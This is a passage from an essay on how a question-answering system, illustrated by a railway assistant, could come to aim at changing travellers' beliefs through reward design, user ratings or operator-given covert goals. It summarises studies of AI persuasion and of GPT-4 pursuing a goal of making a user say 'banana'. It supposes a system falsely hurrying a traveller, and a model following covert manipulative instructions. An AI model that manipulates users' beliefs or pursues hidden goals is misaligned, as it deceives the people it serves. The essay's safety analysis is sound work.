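The answer could be the display of a computation. The screen might show "Probability that the 9:15 is cancelled: 0.97, from the operator's feed at 8:52". This gives a result and its source, as a nurse does when reading out a thermometer. The number is worth displaying only if about 97 in every 100 trains with that figure are cancelled, and the railway has to check this. The computation must also determine what the system displays. Bengio and colleagues point out that a question with contradictory assumptions has no single correct probability, so the training objective would accept any number. A system should refuse such a question, because choosing the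 number freely would let it influence people. Choosing the wording freely raises the same problem, which a fixed template would remove.

Alternatively, the answer could be a claim that the railway takes responsibility for. The railway would then need to record what the system told each traveller, and give travellers somebody to complain to and a way to receive corrections. It would probably also limit the system to subjects on which it was willing to take that responsibility, such as trains and lifts. The railway may want travellers to believe its claims, but it doesn't have to train the system to produce that belief.

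A question-answering system could still acquire the asker's belief as a goal by accident. Suppose a railway pays for a taxi when a traveller relies on a wrong answer from its system, and trains the system to keep these payments low. The railway pays nothing for a wrong answer that nobody believes, so travellers' beliefs now affect the system's score. The railway should instead penalise every false answer, including those that nobody acted on.

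Finally, the answer could be a move under a rule, such as "give the strongest answer that the data feed supports". An inspector would need to be able to tell from the feed and the transcript whether the system had followed it, without finding out how the traveller reacted. Since the plain and emotive answers are equally strong, the railway would also need a rule about delivery, perhaps to use the plainest wording available.

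### Relevance and user ratings

A true answer can still be useless to the asker. If a traveller asks about the bus on her way to a wedding at eleven, a good answer takes account of where she is going and what she already knows. Both are settled before she hears the answer. Since the system can't change them by answering, it can't intend them under the path theorem.

Her future beliefs can still become a target if the railway measures relevance by what happens after the answer. Suppose the system is scored on whether she reaches the wedding. She won't look for the bus unless she believes that the train is cancelled, so her belief becomes a means to the goal, as beans are for the coffee robot. The objective is kind, but it gives the system a reason to use the emotive answer, and even to tell her falsely that the bus is about to leave if she would otherwise dawdle. The railway could avoid this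 by having somebody judge relevance from the question and the answer alone.

User ratings create a similar path. As Bengio and colleagues point out, training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. A traveller's rating may depend partly on what the answer led them to believe. Even if the railway trained the system only on truth, it would create the same kind of path if it then kept whichever version brought the most travellers back.

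How much a system could gain from this depends on how far wording affects belief. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people in the United States to judge factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. On average, people moved towards the AI's position by

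- 10.6 points when it used hedges such as "I'm not sure";
- 15.6 points when its tone was neutral;
- 13.2 points when it used phrases such as "undoubtedly".

Extra citations, facts and statistics added about 3.7 points in the researchers' statistical model. These effects are much smaller than the gap between 0.6 and 0.9 in the three-answer example, but a system that answered millions of questions could still be trained to exploit them.

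Some of this influence was proper. The AI was always right about the factual claims, and the share of them that participants judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Readers have good reason to become more confident when they see more evidence and to be cautious when they see a hedge. But the researchers added the hedges without changing the facts in the response, so the hedges here did not reflect how good the evidence was.

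### Finding the aim in a finished system

In that study, the neutral tone persuaded people most. A system that aimed at the asker's belief might therefore sound as calm and well informed as one that only reported facts, and a designer who checked its answers for pushy language could miss that aim.

Counting manipulative phrases may not be a reliable way to measure a system's influence either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They gave a model a covert goal and, in some conversations, told it to use manipulative techniques. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used these techniques didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded. Its goal came from its instructions, so training a system to tell the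 truth may not be enough if an operator can later give it a covert goal, such as promoting a cousin's taxis.

Ward and colleagues test for an aim in another way, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. They tried this on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, giving it the goal of making a user say "banana". It dropped hints about yellow fruit, stopping when the user said "banana" but continuing when the user said "apple". This is good evidence that it was trying to get the user to say that particular word.

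The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what it was translating, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

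The same difficulty would arise at the station. If a traveller says she already knows that the 9:15 is cancelled, a system with the goal of making her believe this would stop arguing for it. But a system that followed a rule about relevance would also change its answer, and tell her about the bus. A better comparison would vary only how easily she is persuaded, while keeping her question and present beliefs the same. The relevance rule gives the system no reason to answer a trusting traveller differently from a sceptical one.
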